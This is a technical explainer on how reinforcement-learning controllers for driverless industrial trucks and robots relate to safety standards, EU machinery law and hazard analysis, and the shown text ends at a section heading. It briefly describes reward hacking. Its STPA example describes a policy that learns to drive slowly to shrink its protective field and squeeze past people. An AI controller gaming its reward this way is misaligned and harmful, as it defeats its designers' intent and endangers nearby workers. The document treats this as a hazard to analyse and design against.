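# Reinforcement learning in safety-critical control: certification, robots and driverless industrial trucks

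## How a learned controller works and what a safety certificate covers

Reinforcement learning builds a controller by trial and error. A training program lets the controller act, scores the outcome, and adjusts the controller to raise later scores. Engineers use it where nobody can write good control rules by hand, because the surroundings change too much or the consequences of an action appear late. Safety certification is a much older practice in which an independent body examines a machine, or part of one, and confirms in writing that it meets stated requirements. Certification standards assume that people write the software to a specification. Tambon, Laberge and colleagues (2021) reviewed 217 papers, focusing mainly on transport, and concluded in *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?* that no certification method for machine-learning software yet existed.

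Driverless industrial trucks are one kind of machine to which both learned control and safety certification can apply. They move goods on industrial premises. The term covers automated guided vehicles, which follow wires, tape or markers; autonomous mobile robots, which find their way without such aids; and automated forklifts. One of these trucks might, for example, carry a pallet across a warehouse where people also walk.

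### The learned controller

Several times a second, the truck's computer determines where the truck is, how fast it is moving, how far away the nearest object is in each direction and where the pallet has to go. Together, these make up the *state*. The command to the drive and steering motors is the *action*, and the rule that turns states into actions is the *policy*. During training, a program also computes a *reward* after every step. An engineer might set it at +100 for delivering the pallet, −0.1 for each step and −1,000 for touching a person.

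The usual formal frame is the Markov decision process. Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026), in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, define it by five parts: the possible states, the possible actions, the probabilities with which an action leads from one state to the next, the reward function, and a discount factor γ (gamma), which is at least 0 and less than 1. The discount factor makes near rewards count for more than distant ones. Adding up the rewards with that weighting gives the discounted return:

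G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + γ³r₄ + …

where r₁ is the reward after the first step, r₂ the reward after the second, and so on. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected G.

The choice of γ affects safety. At ten steps a second, a collision ten seconds ahead is about 100 steps away. With γ = 0.99, its penalty of 1,000 still counts for about 366 now. With γ = 0.9, it counts for less than 0.03, which is less than the penalty for one step's delay, so training barely rewards slowing down early.

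The return varies from run to run, depending for example on whether a person steps out from behind a rack, so training maximises the expected return, an average over many runs. A truck whose policy has an excellent average return can still hit somebody once in a very large number of trips. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) describes a common remedy, constrained training, which keeps a separate running total of costs, such as near misses, and holds its expected value below a limit. That limit also applies to an average. Neither method protects against reward hacking, in which a policy scores well on the reward but defeats the designer's purpose.

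For a very small problem, the policy could be a table with one row per state. A warehouse has far too many states for that, so the policy is usually a neural network, which consists of layers of simple units. Each unit weights its inputs, adds them up and passes a result to the next layer. Training adjusts the weights, but no single weight corresponds to a rule such as "give way at the end of the aisle". Some policies use only the current state, while others also use a stretch of past observations. If a person has just walked behind a rack, the current scanner reading doesn't show them, and a policy without memory issues the same command as if the aisle had been empty all along.

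Training a neural network is a random process, but the finished network can return identical outputs for identical inputs unless its builders deliberately include random variables (Perez-Cerrolaza, Abella and colleagues, 2023, *Artificial Intelligence for Safety-Critical Systems in Industrial and Transportation Domains*). Two training runs may therefore produce trucks that behave differently, even though each truck can respond the same way every time it is shown exactly the same scene. Writers on certification often call neural networks non-deterministic, which goes too far for most finished networks. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026), which compares aviation certification with AI governance, makes this claim when it holds that a trained network does not meet the assumption that the same input gives the same output. The problem is that nobody can say beforehand what a trained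 truck will do in a scene that no one has tried.

Training takes an enormous number of steps, many of them bad, and engineers cannot try these on real pedestrians, so they train in a simulator first. Imrie and colleagues turn the usual criteria for training data into requirements for the simulator. It must reproduce the real dynamics, cover the environment in which the machine will operate, and supply inputs like those of the real sensors. The training plan must also return the learner to important situations often enough. If the simulated floor has too much grip, the policy will brake too late on the real one. Engineers call such differences between simulated and physical behaviour the sim-to-real gap.

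Each command from a driving policy moves the truck and so affects the states the policy meets next, whereas a network that labels photographs has no influence on the next photograph. A truck that steers slightly too far left at every step can end up in the pedestrian lane, even if no single deviation is large enough to count as an error. Marzari and colleagues point out that a policy can pass a check at each step and still violate safety over a long run, because small errors compound. Imrie and colleagues conclude that engineers should judge safety over sequences of steps, since a single state and action rarely show whether the behaviour is safe.

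A certifier also needs to know whether the policy will change after delivery. The manufacturer can stop training and ship the policy with frozen weights. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA)'s *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) calls the result "learned" AI and distinguishes it from "learning" AI, which keeps adapting in service. For a frozen system, assurance work can be done during design and validation, according to a passage of the roadmap quoted by Urban Air Mobility News. A system that keeps learning may get worse, "ultimately weakening" its original safety profile, according to the FAA, as quoted in Military & Aerospace Electronics' *FAA lays out 'roadmap' for AI safety in aircraft*. A truck that kept learning in service could soon behave differently from the one the assessor examined.

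### Hazards, safety functions and performance levels

In safety engineering, a *hazard* is a potential source of harm, in this case a heavy truck and its load moving among people. *Risk* combines the severity of the harm with its probability. According to the handbook on machine controls from the German institute for occupational safety (IFA, 2017), that probability depends on how much people are exposed to the hazard, how likely a hazardous event is, and whether a person can still avoid or limit the harm. Designers reduce the risk in a fixed order. They first make the machine itself less dangerous, for instance by limiting its speed, then add protective equipment, and finally rely on warnings and training for the risk that remains.

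The truck's protective equipment is typically a safety laser scanner, which monitors an area around the vehicle called the protective field. Any object it detects there triggers a protective stop. Stopping for a person is a *safety function*, meaning that its failure would immediately increase the risk. The function includes every part from the sensor through the logic to the brakes, and a weakness in any part weakens the whole function.

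ISO 13849-1, the international standard for the safety-related parts of machine controls, gives each safety function a *performance level* from a to e. In the current edition, ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2023), a risk estimate sets the required level unless a standard for that type of machine, such as ISO 3691-4 for driverless trucks, already specifies it. IFA describes the estimate as a decision tree based on whether the possible injury is irreversible, whether people are in the danger zone often or for long periods, and whether they can still get out of the way. When the injury is irreversible and people are often present, the required level is d if they can usually avoid the accident and e if they can hardly avoid it.

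Each level corresponds to a band of failure rates. The right-hand column converts the rate into average running time.

| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour | Average hours per dangerous failure |
|---|---|---|
| a | 10⁻⁵ to under 10⁻⁴ | 10,000 to 100,000 |
| b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to under 10⁻⁵ | 100,000 to 330,000 |
| c | 10⁻⁶ to under 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 330,000 to 1 million |
| d | 10⁻⁷ to under 10⁻⁶ | 1 million to 10 million |
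| e | 10⁻⁸ to under 10⁻⁷ | 10 million to 100 million |

Level d therefore means between one dangerous failure per ten million hours and one per million hours. A single truck would have to run continuously for 114 years to reach a million hours, but a fleet of 100 trucks that each run 5,000 hours a year reaches it in two years. A dangerous failure means that the stop would not work if somebody needed it, but it does not by itself cause an accident.

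These figures are easy to misapply to a neural network, because they describe random hardware failures, such as a relay that welds shut or a sensor that dies. Software does not wear out. Its faults are *systematic*, meaning that they are present from the moment somebody makes the mistake and appear whenever the right conditions occur together. ISO 13849-1 therefore sets no failure rate for software. It requires working methods that keep faults out, and more of them at higher levels. A frozen policy that steers wrongly at a certain arrangement of racks also has a systematic fault, and will steer wrongly there every time. Its failure rate in service depends on the warehouse as well as the policy, because the warehouse affects how often the truck meets that arrangement.

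Ordinary measures of machine-learning quality are also far too coarse for safety certification. Perez-Cerrolaza and colleagues observe that 99% accuracy is excellent by the usual standards of AI, but the most demanding safety standards require error rates many orders of magnitude lower than 1%. A policy that issued ten commands a second and got 99% of them right would issue 360 wrong ones an hour. Most of these would do no harm, but someone would have to show this.

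### Declaration, assessment, certificate

Three kinds of assurance have similar names. In a *self-declaration*, the manufacturer assesses its own machine and signs a statement that it conforms to the law. EU machinery law allows this in many cases, but requires the manufacturer to support the statement with a technical file containing the risk assessment, drawings, test results and instructions. In a *third-party assessment*, outside examiners study the design, the tests or the manufacturer's quality system and report what they find, which may be a list of defects. A *certificate* is a third party's written assurance that a product, process or service conforms to specified requirements.

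A certificate therefore covers a specific object assessed against specific criteria, and both can be narrower than a buyer assumes. A laser scanner's certificate covers the scanner, but not a truck whose builder has set the protective field too short. IFA warns that even certified software modules can cause dangerous failures if engineers set the wrong parameters or combine the modules with faulty logic. ISO 13849-1 applies only to the safety-related part of a control system, which on most machines is much smaller than the part that handles normal operation.

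Where no single standard is enough to show that a system is safe, engineers can make a *safety case*, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. For the truck, the top claim might be that it will not injure people in this warehouse at this speed with these loads. Claims about the scanner, the brakes, the floor and the policy support it, each with its own analyses or tests, and an assessor can challenge any of them. A safety case does not transfer responsibility to the software. For aircraft, the FAA says that the AI cannot be accountable and that the designer and the developer are responsible for the system's performance.

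### From specification to test

Engineers justify using conventional software in a safety function through a chain of documents, which ISO 13849-1 draws as a V. Down the left side, they specify the safety function, derive a software specification from it, design the system and then its modules, and write the code. Up the right side, they test each module against its design, then the assembled software against the system design, and finally the complete software against the software specification.

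DGUV's *Fourth edition of EN ISO 13849-1* (2023), a guide from the German accident insurers, lists what the current standard requires in the first document, the specification. For the truck's protective stop, the engineers would state the triggering event (an object in the protective field), the reaction (drive off, brakes on) and the time allowed between them. They would also state the operating modes in which the function must be active, how often they expect it to trigger, what happens if power is lost, which function takes priority in a conflict, and the conditions for driving off again. The specification is reviewed before any design work begins.

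DO-178C, the aviation software standard, requires developers to trace each requirement to the code that fulfils it, and the code back to the requirements. For example, a reviewer can read a line of code equivalent to "if an object is in the field and the truck is moving, stop", find the requirement behind it and see that the line contains two conditions. A tester can exercise both conditions with a few test cases. DO-178C makes this kind of coverage a formal criterion for critical software.

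None of this produces perfect programs. IFA cites about 25 errors per 1,000 lines for ordinary software and two or three for well-written software. But when a test fails, an engineer can trace the failure to a line of code and a requirement, correct the mistake, and work out which tests to repeat.

A learned policy breaks every link. The specification is incomplete, because the engineers chose learning when they could not fully list what the truck should do in each situation, and a reward ranks outcomes without prescribing the right command for each case. The policy consists of weights, so there is no readable code to trace. An aviation study quoted in *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* concludes that the link between requirements and implementation "is statistical rather than deterministic". No finite test set covers every case, because scanner readings vary continuously and the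 network has no short list of conditions to check. Marzari and colleagues hold that testing alone cannot rule out rare failures. Retraining also invalidates the earlier test results, because it can change every weight at once.

Standards committees know about these obstacles but have not fully resolved them. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026), a paper on certifying neural networks in aviation, cites a literature review that found that mathematical verification, monitoring during operation and restrictions on the system's architecture each meet only some of the objectives, and that no single method is sufficient at every level of criticality. For machinery, DGUV notes that the software chapter of ISO 13849-1 has no specific requirements for software that uses AI. Aviation is further along. EUROCAE, a European body for aviation standards, has an AI working group, *WG-114*, whose page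 lists a draft standard for machine learning, ED-324, with a target date of 31 December 2026. A separate report on what reinforcement learning would need beyond that standard is planned for 30 June 2027.

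## Deciding what the learned controller is responsible for

A company that wants to certify a truck with a learned controller first has to decide what the policy is responsible for. If the policy has to detect people and stop for them, the network performs a safety function, and the company has to show that the network, its training and its simulator are good enough for a high performance level. Alternatively, the company can limit the policy to driving and use a safety scanner, a safety controller and the brakes to stop the truck, whatever the policy commands. The evidence about stopping for people then concerns equipment that assessors already know how to judge.

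A design that leaves the stop to conventional equipment is far easier to certify, but the policy still affects safety. It sets how fast the truck approaches a blind corner, and its driving affects how often the scanner has to intervene.

### Three uses of AI in functional safety

Functional safety is the part of a machine's safety that depends on its control and protective systems working correctly. The main international document on AI in this field is the technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024). It covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect people from AI-controlled equipment, and AI as a tool for designing safety functions. The report describes methods and sets no requirements, so nobody can certify a truck to it.

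The identical Indian edition, the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), includes an example classification scheme that splits the three uses into six usage levels. The truck examples in the right-hand column do not come from the scheme.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example on a truck |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Can make automated decisions in a safety-related system | A network detects people and orders the stop |
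| A2 | Works in a safety-related system but makes no automated decisions | A network diagnoses a dirty scanner window |
| B1 | Helps only in development, and the resulting function can decide automatically | A learning program proposes the table that sets the protective field for each speed |
| B2 | Helps only in development, and the resulting function cannot decide automatically | A learning program helps engineers design a diagnostic display |
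| C | Is not part of a safety function but can affect one indirectly | A policy drives the truck |
| D | Has no effect on a safety function, because of segregation and control of its behaviour | A network on a separate computer forecasts pallet demand |

A second axis is the class of technology. Class I technology can meet existing functional safety standards. Class II technology cannot fully meet them, but developers can identify extra methods that close the gap. For Class III, nobody knows a set of methods that would close it. A single controller can contain more than one class. The software libraries that multiply a network's weights may be Class I, while the deep-learning model built on them is more likely to be Class II or III.

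A driving policy belongs at level C, for which the scheme's example is an AI technique that changes how often a safety system has to act. The truck's builder needs a Class II argument for the policy, because the scheme has no adequate methods for Class III at any level from A1 to C. The builder also has to freeze the weights, because the scheme allows learning in service only at level D.

Some simple arithmetic shows why level C deserves attention. ISO 13849-1 estimates the mean time to a dangerous failure of a part that wears out as

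B₁₀D / (0.1 × n)

where B₁₀D is the number of operations after which a tenth of such parts have failed dangerously, and n is the number of operations a year. Suppose that a relay with a B₁₀D of 1.3 million switches at every protective stop, and that the truck runs 5,000 hours a year. If the policy causes ten protective stops an hour, the relay switches 50,000 times a year and the mean time is 260 years. If a retrained policy drives more boldly and causes forty, the mean time falls to 65 years. Nobody has touched the safety equipment, yet one of its parts has become four times as likely to fail dangerously in a given year.

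The three uses also require different work from the builder. For AI inside a safety function, developers define the properties they need at three stages: acquiring data, learning from it and producing outputs. They choose methods for each property, derive acceptance criteria from them, and link those criteria to the tolerable risk in an overall argument, which may be a safety case. In reinforcement learning, most data come from the simulator, so it falls under the first stage. The Indian edition also warns that some functional safety standards explicitly forbid AI.

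When AI controls the equipment and a conventional function protects people, engineers mainly have to show that the protection holds whatever the policy commands. When AI is a design tool, the problem is instead that engineers may trust a proposal without checking it. If a learning program proposes a table of protective fields, they can still test every row against measured braking distances, which they could not do with a network's weights.

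TR 5469 provides methods only for the protective-equipment step, but a reinforcement-learning reward that teaches a truck to pass people slowly seems intended to make the truck itself less dangerous. A builder who wants to count gentle driving as a safety measure therefore has to find the supporting argument elsewhere.

A three-part successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, will contain requirements. According to *Artificial intelligence*, the project page for part 1 from the German standards body DIN, developers are to use that part together with the functional safety standard for their field. Its scope repeats the three uses but extends the design-tool category to include AI that helps verify safety functions. Part 2 gives guidance, according to the *New Work Item Proposal* from the British standards body BSI. Part 3 gives examples of application, and the voting and comment period on its committee draft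 closed on 11 April 2026, according to the ISO/IEC project entry *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*. A committee draft can still change considerably, so it is a poor basis for a certificate.

### What ISO 3691-4 requires of a driverless truck

ISO 3691-4 specifies which safety functions driverless industrial trucks need, whereas ISO 13849-1 does not specify them for any particular machine. The current edition of ISO 3691-4, published in Britain by BSI as *Industrial trucks — Safety requirements and verification* (2023), is a standard for one type of machine, and its requirements take precedence over those of more general standards where they differ.

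The standard's table of safety functions had 27 entries in the 2020 edition, according to TÜV Rheinland's *ISO 3691-4:2020 A Standard for Automated Guided Vehicles*, a guide from a German testing company. Detecting people requires level d, and so does control of the braking system. The parking brake requires only level b. Texas Instruments, a chip maker, lists minimum levels for whole groups of functions without naming the edition:

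| Group of functions | Minimum performance level |
|---|---|
| Detecting people | d or c |
| Braking | d or b |
| Speed control | d or c |
| Emergency stop | d |
| Access to a confined zone | d |
| Operating modes | d or c |
| Stability | c |
| Load handling | b |
| Automatic battery charging | b |
| Warning systems | a |
| Steering | none |

Some groups have two levels because they contain several functions. In braking, for example, level d applies to the service brake and level b to the parking brake. TÜV Rheinland notes that the level for detecting people depends on the direction of travel. The 2023 edition revised the clause containing the table of functions, so a certifier should take the exact entry from that edition, especially for speed control, where the difference between levels c and d changes the design.

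TÜV Rheinland counts the missing level for steering among the standard's limitations. The omission is also an opportunity for the builder of a learned controller, because a policy steers constantly and the table sets no reliability target for steering. The standard relies on the truck stopping in time when somebody is in the way, wherever the policy has steered it.

How far that reliance goes depends on what the stop has to achieve. Under the older European standard, EN 1525, the detection system only had to generate a signal that let the brakes stop the truck. ISO 3691-4 requires the truck to stop before its rigid parts or its load touch a person, so the assessment covers the brakes as well as the sensor. This requirement applies to a stationary person. *A Digital Twin Approach for Adaptive Compliance in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2023), which models these rules for a warehouse robot, quotes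 the clause as excluding "a person stepping into the truck path or moving toward it".

Suppose somebody steps out from behind a rack one metre ahead of the truck. The safety equipment takes 0.3 seconds to react, and the truck then brakes at 1 m/s². From 1.5 m/s it needs almost 1.6 metres to stop, so it hits the person at about 1.1 m/s. From 0.8 m/s it needs less than 0.6 metres and stops in time. The scanner and brakes work correctly in both cases, so the policy's choice of speed determines whether the truck hits the person.

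Dividing responsibility between the policy and the protective equipment is hardest where people may step out in front of the truck, such as at the ends of aisles. If the risk assessment relies on the policy to slow down there, slowing down becomes a safety function that the policy performs. The builder can avoid this by having conventional equipment enforce a low speed in those places. The policy may then slow down further, but the safety argument does not rely on this.

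#### Zones and muting

The standard also regulates the floor the truck drives on, through an annex on operating zones. In an example from TÜV Rheinland, a truck with more than 500 mm of clearance on both sides and ahead may travel at its rated speed if person detection is active at level d. If the detection is *muted*, meaning temporarily switched off, the limit is 0.3 m/s, and the area becomes an operating hazard zone that needs floor markings or extra warnings. Since kinetic energy grows with the square of speed, a truck at 0.3 m/s has one twenty-fifth of the energy it has at 1.5 m/s. The 2020 edition also has restricted and confined zones.

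Navigation can become a safety matter when the truck's position determines when person detection is muted. Trucks need muting at transfer points and in narrow rack aisles, where the scanner would otherwise detect the rack as an obstacle and stop them. Pepperl+Fuchs, a sensor maker, says the truck's position there must be safeguarded or determined at level d under the 2020 edition. If a learned localisation system wrongly placed the truck at a rack, it could switch off person detection in an open aisle. The builder therefore needs a separate safety-rated position signal for muting, even if the policy uses its own estimate for everything else.

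The choice of protective field carries a similar risk. The standard lets a truck switch fields automatically according to its speed, direction or load size. The switch has to follow the measured speed, because a truck can roll faster than the policy commanded, for example down a ramp.

#### Verification

TÜV Rheinland describes a sequence of risk assessment, safety requirements, assessment of the safety-related controls, verification and documentation. Verification includes tests of person detection, stability and structure, as well as functional checks and commissioning at the site. The 2023 edition has a normative annex on how to verify its requirements. The tests concern the truck's protective and mechanical properties, so they can show that the truck stops for a test object but not how a policy behaves in a traffic jam of five trucks.

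Certificates for real trucks follow the same division. According to The Robot Report, a trade publication, TÜV Rheinland certified 13 safety functions on Mobile Industrial Robots' MiR600 and MiR1350. They include person detection, overspeed, field switching and lift-position monitoring. Navigation is not among them, so a buyer cannot rely on the certification for the truck's choice of route.

A new edition of ISO 3691-4 is in preparation. DIN's *Industrial trucks* (2026) lists an international draft from June 2026, with a public enquiry that ran until 9 September. The German version, DIN's *Flurförderzeuge* (2026), has clauses on speed limits and loss of communication, and an annex on the signals a truck may combine to mute its person detection. The scope in BSI's *Industrial trucks. Safety requirements and verification* includes trucks with any type of navigation, so a truck driven by a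 policy falls within the draft. However, the draft does not cover significant hazards from "self-evolving behaviour or logic (e.g, artificial intelligence)".

### What ISO 10218 requires of a robot

The corresponding standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218, revised in 2025. Part 1 covers the robot as its manufacturer delivers it, and Part 2 covers the finished application, including the gripper, the workpiece and the space around them. The functional safety requirements are more explicit than in the 2011 edition, and the revision includes much of ISO/TS 15066, an earlier specification for robots that share a workspace with people.

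*Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) lists four modes for people and robots working together. In a safety-rated monitored stop, the robot stands still and the safety system checks that it stays still. In hand-guiding, a person leads the arm. Speed and separation monitoring slows or stops the robot as a person comes closer, while power and force limiting restricts the force the robot can apply to a person on contact. A learned policy can plan the arm's movements in any mode that lets the arm move by itself, provided a safety-rated system enforces that mode's limit independently of the policy.

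The division between parts 1 and 2 is important for a learned controller. A contact-force limit that suits a padded gripper is unsuitable for one holding a blade. If a policy can choose its own tools or grips, the integrator has to assess every combination it might choose, or physically prevent the dangerous ones.

Conventional equipment can take responsibility for safety away from the policy only if it can bring the machine to a safe state without the policy's help. This is difficult with humanoid robots. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* describes an external safety system that reaches performance level e, but the humanoid's own reaction chain has no established failure rate and therefore no performance level. Cutting the power does not necessarily make the robot safe either, because a robot that balances on two legs may fall when its drives lose power.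 By contrast, the 2026 draft for trucks applies only to machines with at least three wheels that remain stable without power.

### EU law: when a third party must assess the policy

Standards are usually voluntary, but manufacturers must comply with the EU's Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230, which replaces the 2006 Machinery Directive from 20 January 2027. Manufacturers may assess most machines themselves. An annex lists the exceptions, including six categories for which the manufacturer must always involve a *notified body*, an independent organisation that a member state has designated for such assessments.

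Two of the six categories concern machine learning. One covers separately sold safety components "with fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches ensuring safety functions". The other covers machinery with embedded systems of the same kind, but the compulsory assessment applies only to those systems. The manufacturer can have the notified body examine a type, approve a full quality-assurance system, or verify each unit.

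Both categories cover only learned systems that ensure a safety function. A policy that only drives the truck falls outside them, even if it keeps learning in service. Driverless trucks are not otherwise on the list, so a manufacturer that leaves all safety functions to conventional equipment can do its own assessment of the truck and sign the declaration.

It is less clear whether a frozen policy counts as "self-evolving", because the regulation doesn't define the term. Its safety annex requires manufacturers to consider hazards from the intended evolution of a machine's behaviour after it comes onto the market, which suggests that the term covers only policies that keep learning. But the words "using machine learning approaches" could describe how the behaviour was produced, which would include a frozen network. The draft truck standard supports this broader reading by giving artificial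 intelligence in general as an example of self-evolving behaviour, though a draft standard cannot settle what the regulation means.

A manufacturer that puts a frozen network into a safety function would be wise to plan for assessment by a notified body. An unnecessary assessment wastes time and money, but a manufacturer that wrongly skips it has placed a truck on the market without the procedure the law requires.

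#### Duties that apply to every learning machine

The regulation also sets safety requirements that apply whether or not a notified body is involved. The control system of a machine with self-evolving behaviour must not make the machine act beyond its defined task and movement space. People must be able to correct the machine at all times to keep it safe. Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules in a way that could lead to a hazardous situation, and this expressly includes changes during a learning phase. Where relevant, the machine must communicate to operators what it is going to do and why, which is difficult for a neural network because its weights contain no stated reasons.

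*Autonomous mobile machinery*, which travels and works without an operator's constant involvement, must also either move in an enclosed zone surrounded by guards or protective devices, or carry devices that detect people and obstacles nearby. Where relevant, it must have a supervisory function through which a person receives information remotely and can stop the machine, restart it or move it to a safe position. The machine must not be able to operate in autonomous mode while that function is inactive.

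A warehouse operator can also take on the manufacturer's legal obligations by retraining the policy after delivery. This can happen when the manufacturer did not plan the change and it creates a new hazard or a higher risk that calls for further protective measures of the kinds the regulation names. Operators who want to adapt a policy to their own aisles should therefore agree with the manufacturer beforehand on which changes are permitted.

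Manufacturers can rely on standards less here than they are used to. A truck built to a harmonised standard cited in the EU's Official Journal is presumed to meet the legal requirements that the standard covers. The 2023 edition of ISO 3691-4 supports the old directive. The 2026 draft refers to the new regulation, but it is unlikely to be published as a standard before the regulation applies. Its scope also excludes the supervisory function and self-evolving behaviour, so even the finished standard would give no presumption of conformity for two of the subjects on which the regulation adds requirements.

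#### The dispute over the AI Act

The EU's AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, originally added further requirements for machinery. It classes an AI system as high-risk if it is a safety component of a product that is covered by certain laws, including machinery law, and needs third-party assessment. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) stopped the Act's requirements from applying directly to machinery. Replacement requirements are due by 2 August 2028.

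People who work beside these machines have serious grounds to object to removing machinery from the AI Act's obligations. Those obligations were due to apply in full by 2 August 2027, so the removal delays dedicated AI requirements by a year, and their eventual content is uncertain. The amending regulation also narrows what counts as a safety component. An AI system fulfils a safety function if the provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Systems intended solely for automation or performance optimisation do not count. A manufacturer could therefore describe a policy as an efficiency feature even though workers' safety depends every day on how it drives.

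The European Union replies that delays in the standards and assessment bodies companies need to comply made the burden heavier than expected. The recitals describe the amendments as a simplification "without reducing the level of protection for health, safety and fundamental rights". They also allow the AI Act's requirements to be limited in favour of product laws that remain under its direct regime only if those laws provide equivalent protection.

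For machinery, this reply is so far a promise whose value depends on the replacement requirements. But the objection is weaker for a truck that leaves its safety functions to conventional equipment. Its policy would not have been high-risk under the original rules either, because it is not a safety component and the truck needs no third-party assessment. The workers most affected are those near machines in which a learned system detects people or triggers the stop. The Machinery Regulation still requires a notified body to assess these machines if their behaviour counts as self-evolving, so more now depends on that undefined term than before.

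The narrower definition also means that a driving policy's legal and technical classifications can differ. The policy is legally outside the safety function if its provider intends it only to move goods, but it is still at level C in TR 5469 because it affects how often the scanner must act. An assessor who considers only the legal classification would miss the worn relay and the person stepping out from behind the rack.

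### The United States

The United States has no federal equivalent of the EU's conformity assessment for machinery. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) mainly regulates employers, who must keep workplaces free of recognised hazards likely to cause death or serious physical harm. Industry standards help to show which hazards are recognised and which precautions are feasible. ANSI/ITSDF B56.5 covers automatic guided industrial vehicles, R15.08 covers industrial mobile robots, and the 2025 edition of R15.06 adopts ISO 10218 nationally. Customers and insurers may require third-party certificates even where federal law does not. Because OSHA will inspect the employer after an accident, an American warehouse operator has a strong reason to ask the supplier which functions the policy performs.

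### Four decisions for one truck

Suppose a manufacturer wants to use a learned policy on an automated forklift that works among trained warehouse staff. For each task, the manufacturer can decide whether the policy should handle it.

The policy can navigate by choosing the path and the steering commands, for which the truck standard's table sets no performance level. But where the truck mutes its person detection, the builder needs a position signal at performance level d that does not come from the policy. A navigation error elsewhere may still damage goods or block an escape route, so the risk assessment has to cover it.

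The manufacturer should let the policy choose any speed up to a maximum, and use conventional equipment to measure the actual speed and enforce that maximum. The maximum should be lower at blind corners and when the load is raised. *A Digital Twin Approach for Adaptive Compliance in Cyber-Physical Systems* treats reduced speed as an extra layer of safety on top of the emergency stop. On this truck, however, the emergency stop alone does not protect somebody who steps out at a corner, so the enforced limit there is necessary.

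Person detection should stay entirely with the safety scanner, the safety controller and the brakes. The policy can use the same scanner readings to slow down early, which makes the ride smoother and reduces wear. If the manufacturer also wanted a network to detect people, for instance because cameras see overhanging loads that a flat scanner beam misses, it could let the network trigger additional stops and leave the scanner's stop function unchanged. The network would then need level d only if the risk assessment relied on it for that level of risk reduction.

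A falling pallet is dangerous, even though load handling's minimum level of b makes it look like the easiest task to hand over. That level applies only to the listed safety function. A policy can align the forks and lift the load while conventional sensors monitor the lift height and block fast travel when the mast is raised. Stability requires level c and depends on speed, height and load together, so the limits for driving and lifting have to come from the same calculation.

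With this division, the policy stays at level C throughout, and the manufacturer can itself assess the truck under EU machinery law. The levels in the table follow TÜV Rheinland, Texas Instruments and Pepperl+Fuchs.

| Task | What the policy does | What conventional equipment does | Minimum level for that equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation | Chooses the path and steers | Confirms the position wherever person detection is muted | d for the position; none for steering |
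| Speed limiting | Chooses a speed below the limit | Measures the speed and enforces the limit for the zone and load | d or c, depending on the function |
| Person detection | May slow down early, without credit in the safety argument | Detects people and stops the truck | d for detection and braking; c for some detection functions |
| Load handling | Aligns the forks, lifts and lowers | Monitors lift height and restricts travel with a raised load | b for load handling; c for stability |

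## From hazard analysis to safety case: one delivery vehicle worked through

Once a manufacturer has decided which tasks to give a learned policy, its engineers have to work out how the policy could cause harm and turn those findings into requirements. They then train and test the policy against the requirements and assemble the results into a safety case. Manufacturers rarely publish this work. In one public example, Imrie and colleagues at the University of York used a small simulated delivery vehicle to demonstrate AMLAS-RL, a six-stage procedure for building a safety argument about a learned policy. The vehicle failed in the fifth stage, and some of the evidence from the earlier stages is weaker than it looks.

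### Finding the hazards

In a *hazard and operability study*, or HAZOP, a team goes through a design part by part, applies a list of guide words to what the designers intend each part to do, and asks what each deviation would cause. IEC's *Hazard and operability studies (HAZOP studies)* (2016) is the international guide to the method. Classic guide words such as "more" and "reverse" suit pipes and valves, so software engineers use a variant called SHARD, with five guide words of its own. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (Stefanakos, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) adapts the SHARD guide words for a two-armed robot that supports patients during breast X-rays. The truck examples below are not from that paper.

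| Guide word | Deviation | Example on a delivery truck |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | The robot does not act when it should | The truck does not slow down at the end of an aisle |
| Commission | The robot acts without a valid trigger | The truck drives off while somebody is loading it |
| Early | The robot acts too soon | The forks drop before the truck has stopped |
| Late | The robot acts too late | The truck brakes after entering a crossing |
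| Value | The action or the data has the wrong value | The truck turns too sharply for its load |

For each deviation, the team records possible causes, effects, existing protection and any design change it recommends. On the X-ray robot, many hazards came from badly timed actions or people misreading the robot's state rather than from broken parts. The same is likely with a learned policy, since a network can brake half a second late without any part failing.

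Stefanakos and colleagues warn that a SHARD analysis loses much of its value if the finished system differs from the design that was analysed. Nobody knows a learned policy's detailed behaviour until training ends, so the team has to recheck the table against the trained policy.

The second common method, *System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (STPA), looks for accidents in which every part works. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) gives the Mars Polar Lander as an example. Unfolding the lander's legs produced false signals in its touchdown sensors. Such signals were to be expected, but nobody had included them in the software requirements. The software registered a landing and shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface.

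STPA treats safety as a problem of control. Analysts first define the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that lead to them. They then draw the control structure, which shows what each controller commands and what feedback it receives, and look for *unsafe control actions*. Finally, they work out how each of these could come about. According to the handbook, as quoted in *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025), a control action can be unsafe in four ways:

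- The controller does not provide it when it is needed.
- The controller provides it when it causes a hazard.
- It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order.
- It lasts too long or stops too soon.

A driverless truck could have an accident of this kind with its scanner, field switching and policy all working as built. If the protective field shrinks at low speed, as the truck standard allows, and the reward penalises protective stops, the policy might learn to drive slowly to keep the field small, and squeeze past people it should have waited for.

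Leveson and Thomas report that in every comparison STPA found all the accident scenarios that older methods found, and more, at lower cost. Leveson developed STPA, so this is an advocate's summary. An assessor can combine STPA with another method, as Stefanakos and colleagues did when they used SHARD for technical and procedural deviations and STPA for the interaction between the robot and its users.

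### RL-STPA: hazard analysis by experiment

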